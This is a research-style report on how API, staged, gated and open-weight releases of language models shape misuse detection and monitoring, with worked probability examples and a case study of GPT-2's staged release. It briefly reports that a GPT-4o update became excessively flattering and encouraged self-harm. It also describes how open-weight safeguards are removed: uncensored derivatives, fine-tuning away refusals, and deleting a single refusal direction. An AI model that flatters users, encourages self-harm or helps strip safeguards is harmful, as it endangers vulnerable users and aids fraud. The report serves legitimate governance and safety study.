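# What staged and open releases of large language models reveal about misuse and monitoring after release

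## Ways of releasing a model and what each lets the developer see

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as answers, summaries, letters or working code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek train these models and must each decide how to let other people use them. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet. It can give a small group access first and then widen access in planned steps, which is called staged release. Or it can publish the model as a file that anyone can copy.

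Much of the debate over these options concerns how much misuse each makes possible. Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm, such as fraud, intrusion into computer systems or covert propaganda. The form of release also determines who can notice misuse. A company that answers every request itself can check those requests for misuse, while one that has published the model as a file usually can't see what people do with it.

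A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model and turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or with companies the developer authorises to run them, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because most developers who publish weights don't release their training data and code.

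### One request, followed twice

Suppose someone wants a message that looks as if it came from a bank, to trick customers into giving up their passwords.

One way to use a model is through the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. The user opens an account, receives a key, and sends the key with each request. The servers check the key, usually filter the request for prohibited uses, run the model, and may filter the answer before sending it back. The developer can keep a log of requests, answers and accounts, and the model's weights stay on its servers. If a reviewer later finds fifty fake bank messages under one account, the developer can close that account.

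Even when a developer serves its model through an API, it sees only part of how the model is used. An account may belong to a firm whose own customers typed the requests, and developers do not log everything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that API providers can monitor usage but have a narrow view of what customers actually do with the model.

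The other way is to download the weights from a public repository such as Hugging Face and open them with a program such as llama.cpp, which loads them into the computer's memory and runs them there. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) lists what else this requires, mainly a file format the program can read and scripts for converting weights into it. When the person types the same request, their own computer generates the message, with or without an internet connection. The repository counts the download, but the developer receives nothing it could log, and any record of the exchange is on the person's own disk.

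If the model refuses, the would-be fraudster can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples until it complies. The result is a derivative, a modified or repackaged copy of a released model. People also upload derivatives to repositories, including uncensored models, from which someone has deliberately removed the trained refusals. The fraudster may therefore only need to pick a different file. No outsider has a chance to notice anything until the bank customer opens the message.

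Hardware limits who can take this second route, at least with the biggest models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, even at reduced numerical precision. A small model that DeepSeek derived from its R1 system, by contrast, runs on a personal computer. People can also run downloaded weights on machines rented from a cloud company. The cloud company then holds an account in somebody's name, but the model's developer still sees nothing.

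### The forms of release

The usual vocabulary for release comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the model through a website or app), API, downloadable, and fully open (data and code come with the weights). The paper draws on releases between 2018 and 2022, including OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, the first planned staged release.

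The current version of the scale, a table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has seven rows. It divides API access in two, because some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and it divides open releases into three, according to what is public besides the weights and whether a licence restricts use. Staged release no longer has its own row, which seems right because staging means moving through the levels over time, and a developer can stop partway. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, describes starting with an API for a limited population, then giving everyone monitored access, and then possibly releasing the weights.

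Gating is also possible at more than one point on the scale. In a gated release, people must apply, identify themselves or pass some vetting before they get access, and a developer can require this for an API or for a download. The application form may look the same in both cases, but what the developer can still do after release differs.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They oppose publishing the weights of the most capable systems, so they have a reason to stress what a developer loses by publishing. But Tse and colleagues and Thinking Machines, who both favour openness, give much the same account.

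| Form of release | Can the developer observe use? | Identify the user? | Restrict access? | Patch the model? | Withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Yes | Yes, its own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted users, through the developer's service | Yes | Yes, checked beforehand | Yes, user by user | Yes | Yes |
| Public API | Yes, as far as it keeps logs | The account; not always the person behind it | Yes, by account or rate limit | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
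| API with fine-tuning | Yes, including the training examples customers send | The account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights run by a commercial host | Usually only the host can | The host knows the account | The host can | The host decides whether to adopt a fix | The host can stop its own service |
| Gated weights | Not after download | The applicant; not whoever gets a copy later | Only before download | Only by offering a new version | It can close the download; copies remain |
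| Open weights on private machines | No | No | Only on paper, through a licence | Only by offering a new version | No |

The sharpest change comes when the weights leave the developer's control. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line at public availability, which broadens access and allows easier customisation and local use but leaves the developer unable to rescind access or to monitor or moderate use. Gated weights are a borderline case. The developer knows who applied, but Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads, since an approved user can send the file to someone else. Staged release can fail in a similar way. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

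Fine-tuning through an API is the most permissive form of release in which the developer keeps control of the model. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, acknowledges that it allows worse misuse than plain API access. Customers can train a model to stop refusing requests, but the training happens on the provider's machines, so the provider can inspect it and cut the customer off.

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last two columns. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe how an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for every copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. A repository can delete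 its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has stored or re-uploaded the file still has it. A licence can be enforced only against people who can be found and sued. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in military applications that their licence prohibited.

Toh and Jain note that the developer loses its powers over downloaded copies but keeps them over any service it runs itself. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model and also sold access to it through its own API, so V3 belongs in two rows of the table. Even a complete log from that API would cover only the customers who used it.

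### When another company runs the model

A commercial host is a company that runs a model, often an open-weight one, and offers paid or free access to it. Requests reach the host's servers, so the host can record them even if it didn't make the model, but the developer may never learn of them.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that only Amazon's staff operate. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, customers' requests or the model's answers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon runs automated checks for violations of its own terms or the developer's, and stores inputs and outputs for certain models.

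AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon keeps requests and answers and shares them with the model's developer. Customers must accept this mode to use certain models. In another mode, Amazon writes no requests or answers to durable storage. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock neither stores nor shares such data, which is true for many models but not all. What a developer sees through a host therefore depends on the retention setting and the contract. A developer that has already published its weights probably has less bargaining power, since a host can download them like anyone else.

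*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem more generally. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It relays the finding that developers do not know how their models are used unless the company deploying the model monitors use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information back. Developers, hosts and application providers each have part of the information.

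### What outsiders see

So far the question has been what the developer can see. The public's view is almost the reverse.

The company behind a closed model may have excellent logs, but outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish from them. Rao and colleagues mention that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, that promises of privacy to business customers can block disclosure, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Outside researchers also cannot inspect the model's internals to check a claim about it, so often they can only send it questions and read the answers.

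Open weights let anyone study a model in much more depth. Researchers can examine the weights directly, repeat the developer's safety tests, and find out what the model does once its safeguards are removed. Thinking Machines credits this kind of access with the discovery that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activity, which an attacker can delete. This access does not show the developer who is running the model or for what purpose. Open-weight releases may also come with little documentation. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Only gpt-oss came with published tests of deliberate tampering, and none of the ten reports mentioned staged release or methods for tracing copies, though they caution that this does not prove the companies did nothing.

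Ways of releasing a model differ in observability, meaning how likely someone is to notice a given act of misuse and who that would be. Observability depends on the circumstances of use as much as on the model. For example, the same fake bank message, generated by the same weights, is more observable on Bedrock than on a laptop.

### Six assumptions

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as a companion to a more general one. They found that many of the general framework's protocols were written on the assumption that the developer could gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. This is understandable if people think of a model as an online service, but it involves six assumptions.

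1. Use passes through the developer's systems. With an API this is close to a physical fact, since the weights are on the developer's machines and a request has to go there to get an answer.
2. Those systems record misuse. A company that already meters every request in order to charge for it seems only a short step from keeping the text.
3. Whoever notices misuse reports it. An API has one operator with a name, a usage policy and staff who enforce it, so there is an obvious party to expect a report from.
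4. Harm can be traced to a model. An API log can tie a particular answer to an account, a time and a version of the model, and an investigator could match a suspicious message against it.
5. The developer can restrict, patch or withdraw the model. Everyone on an API uses the copy the developer serves, so one change reaches all of them.
6. Silence means little misuse. If an operator is watching all the traffic and would speak up, then hearing nothing from it is informative.

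The sixth depends on the ones before it, so we first need to settle what a count of known cases can measure. The evidence that follows comes from staged releases, from GPT-2 to the models of 2026; developers' accounts of their own logs; counts of modified copies on public repositories; outside investigators who scan networks, set up decoys or work backwards from a crime; laboratory tests; and laws and company policies on who must report what.

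## What a count of misuse cases can and cannot show

Most acts of misuse never become published cases. Before anyone can read about a fake bank message that a criminal wrote with a language model, there has to be some evidence that a model was involved. Somebody must then recognise what the model was for, and somebody must work out which model it was and publish the finding. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel of six filters, and point out that the biases at the different stages multiply. Three filters are enough for comparing forms of release:

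published cases = true misuse × share that leaves a visible trace × share recognised as misuse × share tied to a model and published

Each share applies only to the acts that got through the filter before it.

| Factor | Meaning | Who controls it under an API | Who controls it under open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True misuse | All acts of misuse in a given period, known or unknown | Mostly the users; the developer can block some | The users |
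| Visible trace | Evidence that a model was in use, where someone besides the user can find it | The developer, through what it logs and for how long | The user, unless a host keeps logs |
| Recognised as misuse | Someone examines the trace and sees a harmful purpose | The developer's detectors and reviewers | Whoever finds the trace, such as a host, a security company or the police |
| Tied to a model and published | Someone identifies the model and makes the case public | The developer, which already knows the model | An investigator, who must first identify the model |

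A fake bank message in a customer's inbox is a trace of fraud, but it counts as a visible trace here only if something about it suggests that a language model was used.

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, misuse often leaves a trace only if the user makes a mistake. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a story from WIRED, reports that the security company CrowdStrike could tell which models four hacking groups used because all four had left their own servers open to the web. The models were mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, and some were DeepSeek's open-weight models. CrowdStrike could not have studied a group this way if the group had secured its servers, whichever models it used.

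A developer with a complete log may still fail to recognise misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues give the example of searching software for security holes, which both attackers and defenders do (*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). Someone who finds a hacker's server may recognise misuse more easily, since stolen files stored with the prompts make their purpose fairly clear.

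The number of misuse cases that a company reports depends partly on how many it chooses to publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents only some of the cases the company found, so a count of them is lower than the number Anthropic found and even further below the number that occurred.

### Equal misuse, unequal counts

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people commit 1,000 acts of misuse through an API and another 1,000 with open weights.

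- API: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 180 published cases
- Open weights: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 published cases

A reader who saw only the published cases would find 45 times as much misuse of the API, although the true amounts are equal. Most of the gap comes from visibility, where the API's share is 18 times as large. The API's last share is 2.5 times as large, which brings the total to 45. Recognition makes no difference, because the example gives both sides the same share of 0.4.

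Running the formula backwards to correct the counts might work tolerably well for the API, since the developer can estimate its own shares. For open weights, four published cases would imply 1,000 acts if the visible share is 0.05, 5,000 if it is 0.01, and 250 if it is 0.2, and nobody knows which of these is closest. Chance also matters with so few cases, since the same 1,000 acts could easily have produced two cases or six.

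Mengesha and colleagues made a real comparison of this sort, though it concerns accidental harm. They estimated that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The OECD's incident monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Few of the estimated conversations would have led to an injury that a newspaper could report, so underreporting doesn't explain the whole gap between the estimates and the monitor's counts. Still, the entries rose almost tenfold while the estimated harm rose by a factor of 1.7. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support roughly tripled, so the estimated harm per conversation fell.

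They could make that estimate only because OpenAI had published figures from its own service, including the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. They also had to assume that other companies' users behave similarly. No company has comparable figures for a model that people run on their own computers. Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because attackers do not disclose what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited.

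Most public databases start from news stories, which adds a further distortion. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that these databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that incident data typically reflect how people report more than what occurs. A model's rank by number of incidents may therefore depend largely on how well known it is.

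### What silence is worth

Suppose now that a developer releases a model and a month passes without any published case. How reassuring is that?

How much it means that no misuse has surfaced depends on how likely misuse was to surface. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, each release has an even chance of serious misuse, which would surface within a month with probability 0.6 under an API and 0.1 under open weights. Of 200 API releases, 100 would have serious misuse, and it would surface in 60 of them. That leaves 140 releases where none has surfaced after a month, and 40 of those have serious misuse, so the chance has fallen from 50% to about 29%. Of 200 open-weight releases, misuse would surface in only 10. That leaves 190 where none has surfaced, and 90 of those, or about 47%, have serious misuse.

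If *a* is the chance that serious misuse occurred, as estimated before looking for reports, and *s* is the chance that such misuse would have been reported, then the chance that it occurred when no reports appear is *a*(1 − *s*) / (*a*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *a*). This assumes that nobody publishes a false report.

The fall from 50% to 47% is small but real, because silence is somewhat more likely when there is no misuse than when there is. Unless *s* is exactly zero, silence is therefore some evidence of no misuse. People probably give this evidence too much weight more often than they ignore it. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts. People who disagree about a quiet period, as they did after Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 2026, may be disagreeing about *s*.

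The longer a model is out without any misuse being discovered, the stronger the evidence that there is none. If misuse under open weights has an independent 10% chance of being discovered each month, about nine months without a discovery are as strong evidence as one month under the API, and a year without one lowers the probability of misuse to 22%.

However, the months may not be independent. Suppose half of all serious misuse is careless and surfaces with probability 0.2 a month, while the other half is careful and never surfaces. The average in the first month is still 0.1, and the chance of serious misuse after one silent month is still 47%. But after a silent year it is 35%, and it never falls below a third, because waiting cannot rule out misuse that leaves no trace. This seems closer to the case of downloaded weights, where someone who keeps everything on one machine in January will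 probably do the same in June.

The calculation also changes if the harm is conspicuous. An attack that shut down a chain of hospitals would become public within days, whatever model the attackers used. With *s* at 0.95, a month of silence lowers the probability that such an attack happened from 50% to about 5%, for open weights as much as for an API. If the hospitals did shut down, the lack of any mention of a language model would be weak evidence that the attackers hadn't used one, since the victims see the outage and not the software that helped to cause it.

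So silence after an open-weight release is decent evidence against spectacular harm and poor evidence against fraud, covert propaganda or patient intrusion.

### Shares that change over time

Even when the share of misuse that ends up in published cases is unknown, counts from the same source can be compared over time. If that share stays the same for an API from one year to the next, a doubling of published cases means a doubling of misuse. Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking at trends for this reason, provided that the method of measurement doesn't change.

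Counts of misuse cases from different years are often hard to compare because detection changes. When a model is offered through an API, the developer's detectors improve and its logs accumulate. The developer can run this year's detector over last year's logs, if it kept them, and find cases it missed. The index of incidents in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring against AI harms, has this problem. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which partly reflect how much each company invests in detection, and the companies' criteria may change over time. It also uses a database built from press reports. Growing public attention to AI raises the number of reported incidents, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine, which lowers it. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the proposal.

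Misuse of open-weight models mostly gets harder to investigate over time. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) documents that people repackage and redistribute one another's uncensored models. A file may therefore change hands and names several times before a criminal uses it, which makes the original model harder to identify. But security companies also gain experience, and a criminal who stays active for years has more chances to make a mistake.

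To continue the invented example, suppose true misuse stays at 1,000 acts for both the API and open weights. The API developer's detectors improve, and the share of misuse it recognises rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Modified copies make models harder to identify, and the last share for open weights falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Published cases rise from 180 to 270 for the API and fall from 4 to 2 for open weights. The ratio of API cases to open-weight cases triples, from 45 to 135, although the amount of misuse has not changed.

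### When a banned user moves to another model

Displacement occurs when an API developer bans someone who then continues the misuse through another account or model. Some company still has a log of the activity if they open a new account on the same service or switch to a competitor. If they download an open-weight model, there may be no record of it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the API developer bans the people behind 300 of its 1,000 acts of misuse. Of those 300 acts, 100 stop and 200 move to open weights. If the shares stay as they were in the first example, published API cases fall from 180 to 126, and published cases for open weights rise from 4 to about 5. Total published cases fall by 29%, but true misuse falls by only 5%, from 2,000 acts to 1,900. The bans reduced misuse, but a developer that looked only at its own figures would overestimate by how much.

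How much displacement to expect depends on the user. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say that a bad actor can simply replace one model with another only if they know that the other model exists and can do the job, and can switch without much trouble. They think switching is usually easy, but that moving from a closed model to an open one may be harder because of the computing power and technical work involved. This is a reason to expect less than complete displacement. A fraudster who needs only plausible letters can use a small model on a laptop, but a group that relies on a leading closed model for long autonomous attacks may have to accept something weaker or slower.

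Many users also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform, and that actors may use different models at different points in their work. The hackers CrowdStrike described, for example, used both Claude and DeepSeek. Williams and colleagues add that two models with different strengths can together enable more harm than either could alone. When an operation uses several models, a ban by one developer may remove only part of it, and that developer's log would have covered only that part.

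Developers cannot easily measure how many banned users move elsewhere, because they can no longer observe those users after the ban. This also limits a workaround that Tse and colleagues suggest, in which the developer of an open-weight model watches for abuse of comparable closed models and infers what people are doing with its own. The method can reveal types of misuse that the developer hadn't thought of. It is less useful for estimating how much misuse occurs, since the people who choose open weights may be those whom closed services have banned or who expected a ban. Tse and colleagues say that such methods do not close the visibility gap.

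### Marginal risk

If banned users can already turn to one open-weight model, how much harm does publishing another do? Kapoor and colleagues put this kind of question at the centre of the debate in 2024. They argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already make possible. To show that an open-weight model's release adds to phishing risk, one therefore has to show that it leads to more or worse phishing than there would have been otherwise, not just that the model can write a phishing email.

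The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this left the studies insufficient on their own to demonstrate added risk, but did not make them wrong.

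Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, and pointed to several real incidents. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

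That last reason treats a lack of published cases as evidence of a lack of misuse. Fake images become visible when people share them, but a search for vulnerabilities on a private computer may leave nothing for outsiders to find, so visibility could explain some of the contrast between the two verdicts. The other two reasons do not depend on published cases, and the verdict they support was reasonable for the models of early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, so their verdict is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

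Later critics have mostly questioned the choice of baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and whether a company may include its own. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers use baselines inconsistently. A baseline that includes existing models rises with every release. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, every increase looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore asks companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk first and compare marginal risk against that. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight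 release against the previous one a slippery slope.

Competition makes this worse. Williams and colleagues found that, of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed for weakening their safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without equivalent safeguards, though OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival. Under such rules, the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the concept as an excuse for adding to a total risk that is already unacceptable.

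These are good objections to a moving baseline. But anyone enforcing a fixed limit on total risk still has to estimate that total, and so needs to know how much harm a model does.

To know how much misuse a released model adds, one needs to estimate how much misuse involves the model and how much of that would have happened anyway with another tool. For open-weight models, both estimates are missing. A closed developer can at least attempt the comparison for the cases it finds. Anthropic, for example, tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation, compared with the same operation without it. Nobody has the records to do this for a model that people run on their own computers. Casper and colleagues observe that cost-benefit analysis is harder because it is difficult to track how open-weight models spread and what people do with them.

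In the invented example, four published cases were consistent with between 250 and 5,000 acts of misuse. If between a tenth and nine tenths of those acts would not have happened without the release, then the release added between 25 and 4,500 acts. A supporter of open weights can cite the four cases and say there is no sign of much added harm, and a critic can reply that four is about what one would expect even if the harm were large.

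*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to improve on case counts by first estimating the risk of a scenario without language models and then estimating what they add. The first step relies heavily on historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement. This is a sensible place to start, but there is no comparable history for crimes committed with open-weight models.

In practice, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, anyone who alleges added harm in effect has to show it, and open weights make the evidence hard to collect. A regulator who instead asked developers to show that a release had added no harm would face the same lack of evidence.

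## Early staged and gated releases: GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, yet it could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, such as writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and published a version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

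In a May update to the same post, OpenAI said that between steps it hoped to learn how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help that took, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for legitimate uses. It also wanted evidence of actual use and experts' inferences about "unobservable uses", which implies that it expected the evidence to be incomplete.

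OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages about three months apart. Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the release, later wrote that the time between stages is meant for monitoring malicious actors and studying possible harms, and that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

At each step OpenAI published the model's weights for anyone to download. Even in February, use of GPT-2 did not pass through OpenAI's systems, so the company had no logs of what people did with it. In May a developer named Adam King opened Talk to Transformer, a website where visitors could try the newly released models. King was in a better position than OpenAI to see what visitors to his site typed into GPT-2.

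### Watching the forums

Since OpenAI had no logs, it watched public forums and chat groups where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. It sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier had little of either. People in the middle tier could build a malicious product, such as a spam generator. The highest tier was advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups that have long-term aims and often work for a state. OpenAI also consulted outside security experts.

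In its report on the release, OpenAI said it had found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The discussion had faded by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to have limited technical skill. OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal what state-level groups were doing. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing code or instructions to do so.

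This kind of monitoring could only detect people who mentioned their plans somewhere OpenAI was looking. It would have missed a spammer who ran GPT-2 at home and told nobody. The finding about limited skill has a similar weakness, because skilled attackers have good reasons not to discuss their plans in public. Monitoring public forums will therefore mostly find unskilled people, whether or not skilled ones exist.

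By mid-May the two largest versions were not yet public, so most of the discussion must have been about either a very small model or a larger one that the participants couldn't get. We can therefore infer little from their loss of interest about what they would have done with the full model.

In the month of the final release, Hagendorff (2019) doubted in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that the monitoring was reliable. He pointed out that OpenAI and its partners could mostly see public plans and cases of misuse, and would miss private ones and advanced persistent threats. OpenAI had largely conceded this in its report, which acknowledged that the lack of evidence did not rule out misuse and that groups working for states were harder to monitor. In November, OpenAI repeated that it could not be aware of all threats.

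OpenAI continued to monitor misuse of GPT-2 after its release. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported significant discussion of misuse after GPT-2's first release in spring 2019, but fewer instances of experimentation and no successful deployments since then. It also reported that discussion of misuse was correlated with media coverage of language models. The number of forum posts may therefore have reflected publicity as much as intent. When media coverage fell, posts would probably have declined whether would-be spammers had given up or had only stopped discussing what they were doing.

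To assess state-backed groups, the GPT-3 researchers consulted professional threat analysts, who had found no discernible change since GPT-2's release in operations that might benefit from a language model. This is better evidence than forum posts because it doesn't depend on attackers talking about their work. But analysts can detect only changes large enough to be visible from outside an operation. They might have missed a propaganda unit that used GPT-2 to draft one post in ten.

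The assessment also included an argument that did not depend on observation. Nobody had convincingly shown that language models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were still at an early stage. The GPT-3 researchers gave the example of a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time. Someone would still have to read every post to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. This explains fairly well why attackers might have tried GPT-2 and dropped it.

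### What the research partners found

OpenAI also shared the larger models with four universities under legal agreements before publishing them. According to OpenAI's August description of the partnerships, Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned.

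The Cornell researchers had already found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had generated the samples and periodically picked some to show, to imitate how a disinformation operation might work. For the final release, the researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07 out of 10, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase from the 774-million version to the full model made it more inclined to publish the full model.

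This marginal-risk argument has the problem with moving baselines that critics of the approach later raised. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, but the model OpenAI released in August already had most of that gain. The scores also cover only part of what makes a model useful to a spammer, who wants thousands of messages and cares how many drafts have to be thrown away as well as how convincing the good ones are. In February, OpenAI had said that GPT-2 often needed a few tries and that it produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics.

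Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. The experiment showed that extremists with the skills and the texts could do the same, but it was not evidence that any had. Partners can contribute this kind of research without OpenAI having to catch anyone misusing the model.

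OpenAI also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to distinguish GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The resulting detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI judged that it was not accurate enough to be used alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

Detectors needed such high accuracy because machine-written text was rare. Suppose a social network has a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 1,000, and a detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It flags 950 of GPT-2's posts but also 49,950 posts by people, so fewer than 2% of the flagged posts are GPT-2's. At 99.9% accuracy, about half of the flagged posts are GPT-2's, and at 99.99%, about 91% are. These numbers are illustrative, and detectors could do worse in practice, since OpenAI noted that attackers could evade them by fine-tuning the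 model or changing how they sampled text from it.

People who misused GPT-2 without discussing it on a forum might still have left plenty of generated text online, but investigators had no reliable way to recognise that text. OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as information about the account behind a post. Social networks and email providers hold this metadata, so they had a better chance than OpenAI of catching GPT-2 spam.

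OpenAI chose its own partners, which could have affected what they looked for or were willing to publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access. This could widen the range of uses examined before release. It would also ease the suspicion that testers might lose access for publishing unflattering results.

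### Did the lack of evidence justify the release?

In August OpenAI had said that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. Monitoring could therefore, in principle, have led OpenAI to delay or withhold the full model.

The lack of observed misuse supported OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but it was better evidence about some attackers than about others. OpenAI might well have noticed a low-skilled attacker who asked for help on a popular forum. It had little chance of noticing a competent spammer and almost none of noticing a state-backed group. The monitoring was therefore reasonable evidence against widespread, open misuse of GPT-2, but quite weak evidence against quiet misuse by skilled attackers, who were also the most likely to succeed.

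The months of monitoring also concerned the smaller versions. OpenAI therefore had to assume that the full model would not be much more useful to attackers than those versions when it concluded that the full model was safe to publish. The credibility scores gave some support for this assumption, but it could not be supported by what was found on the forums.

The decision still looks right in hindsight. Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's original announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the release after five years in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. OpenAI had pictured attackers with roughly its own skills and resources, and few such groups exist. In his view, misuse at scale had to wait for very simple interfaces like ChatGPT's. He also thought the most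 disruptive use up to then was one OpenAI hadn't listed, producing low-grade content to make money online.

Clark might have missed small-scale spam, but if people had used GPT-2 to produce enough propaganda to matter politically, someone would probably have noticed within five years.

Clark also thinks OpenAI should have done more experiments to back up its list. For instance, OpenAI warned about impersonation without testing whether GPT-2 could impersonate anyone, though it did have a study comparing synthetic news with real news. Experiments like that can show what a model makes possible even when nobody can observe its users.

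### Replication

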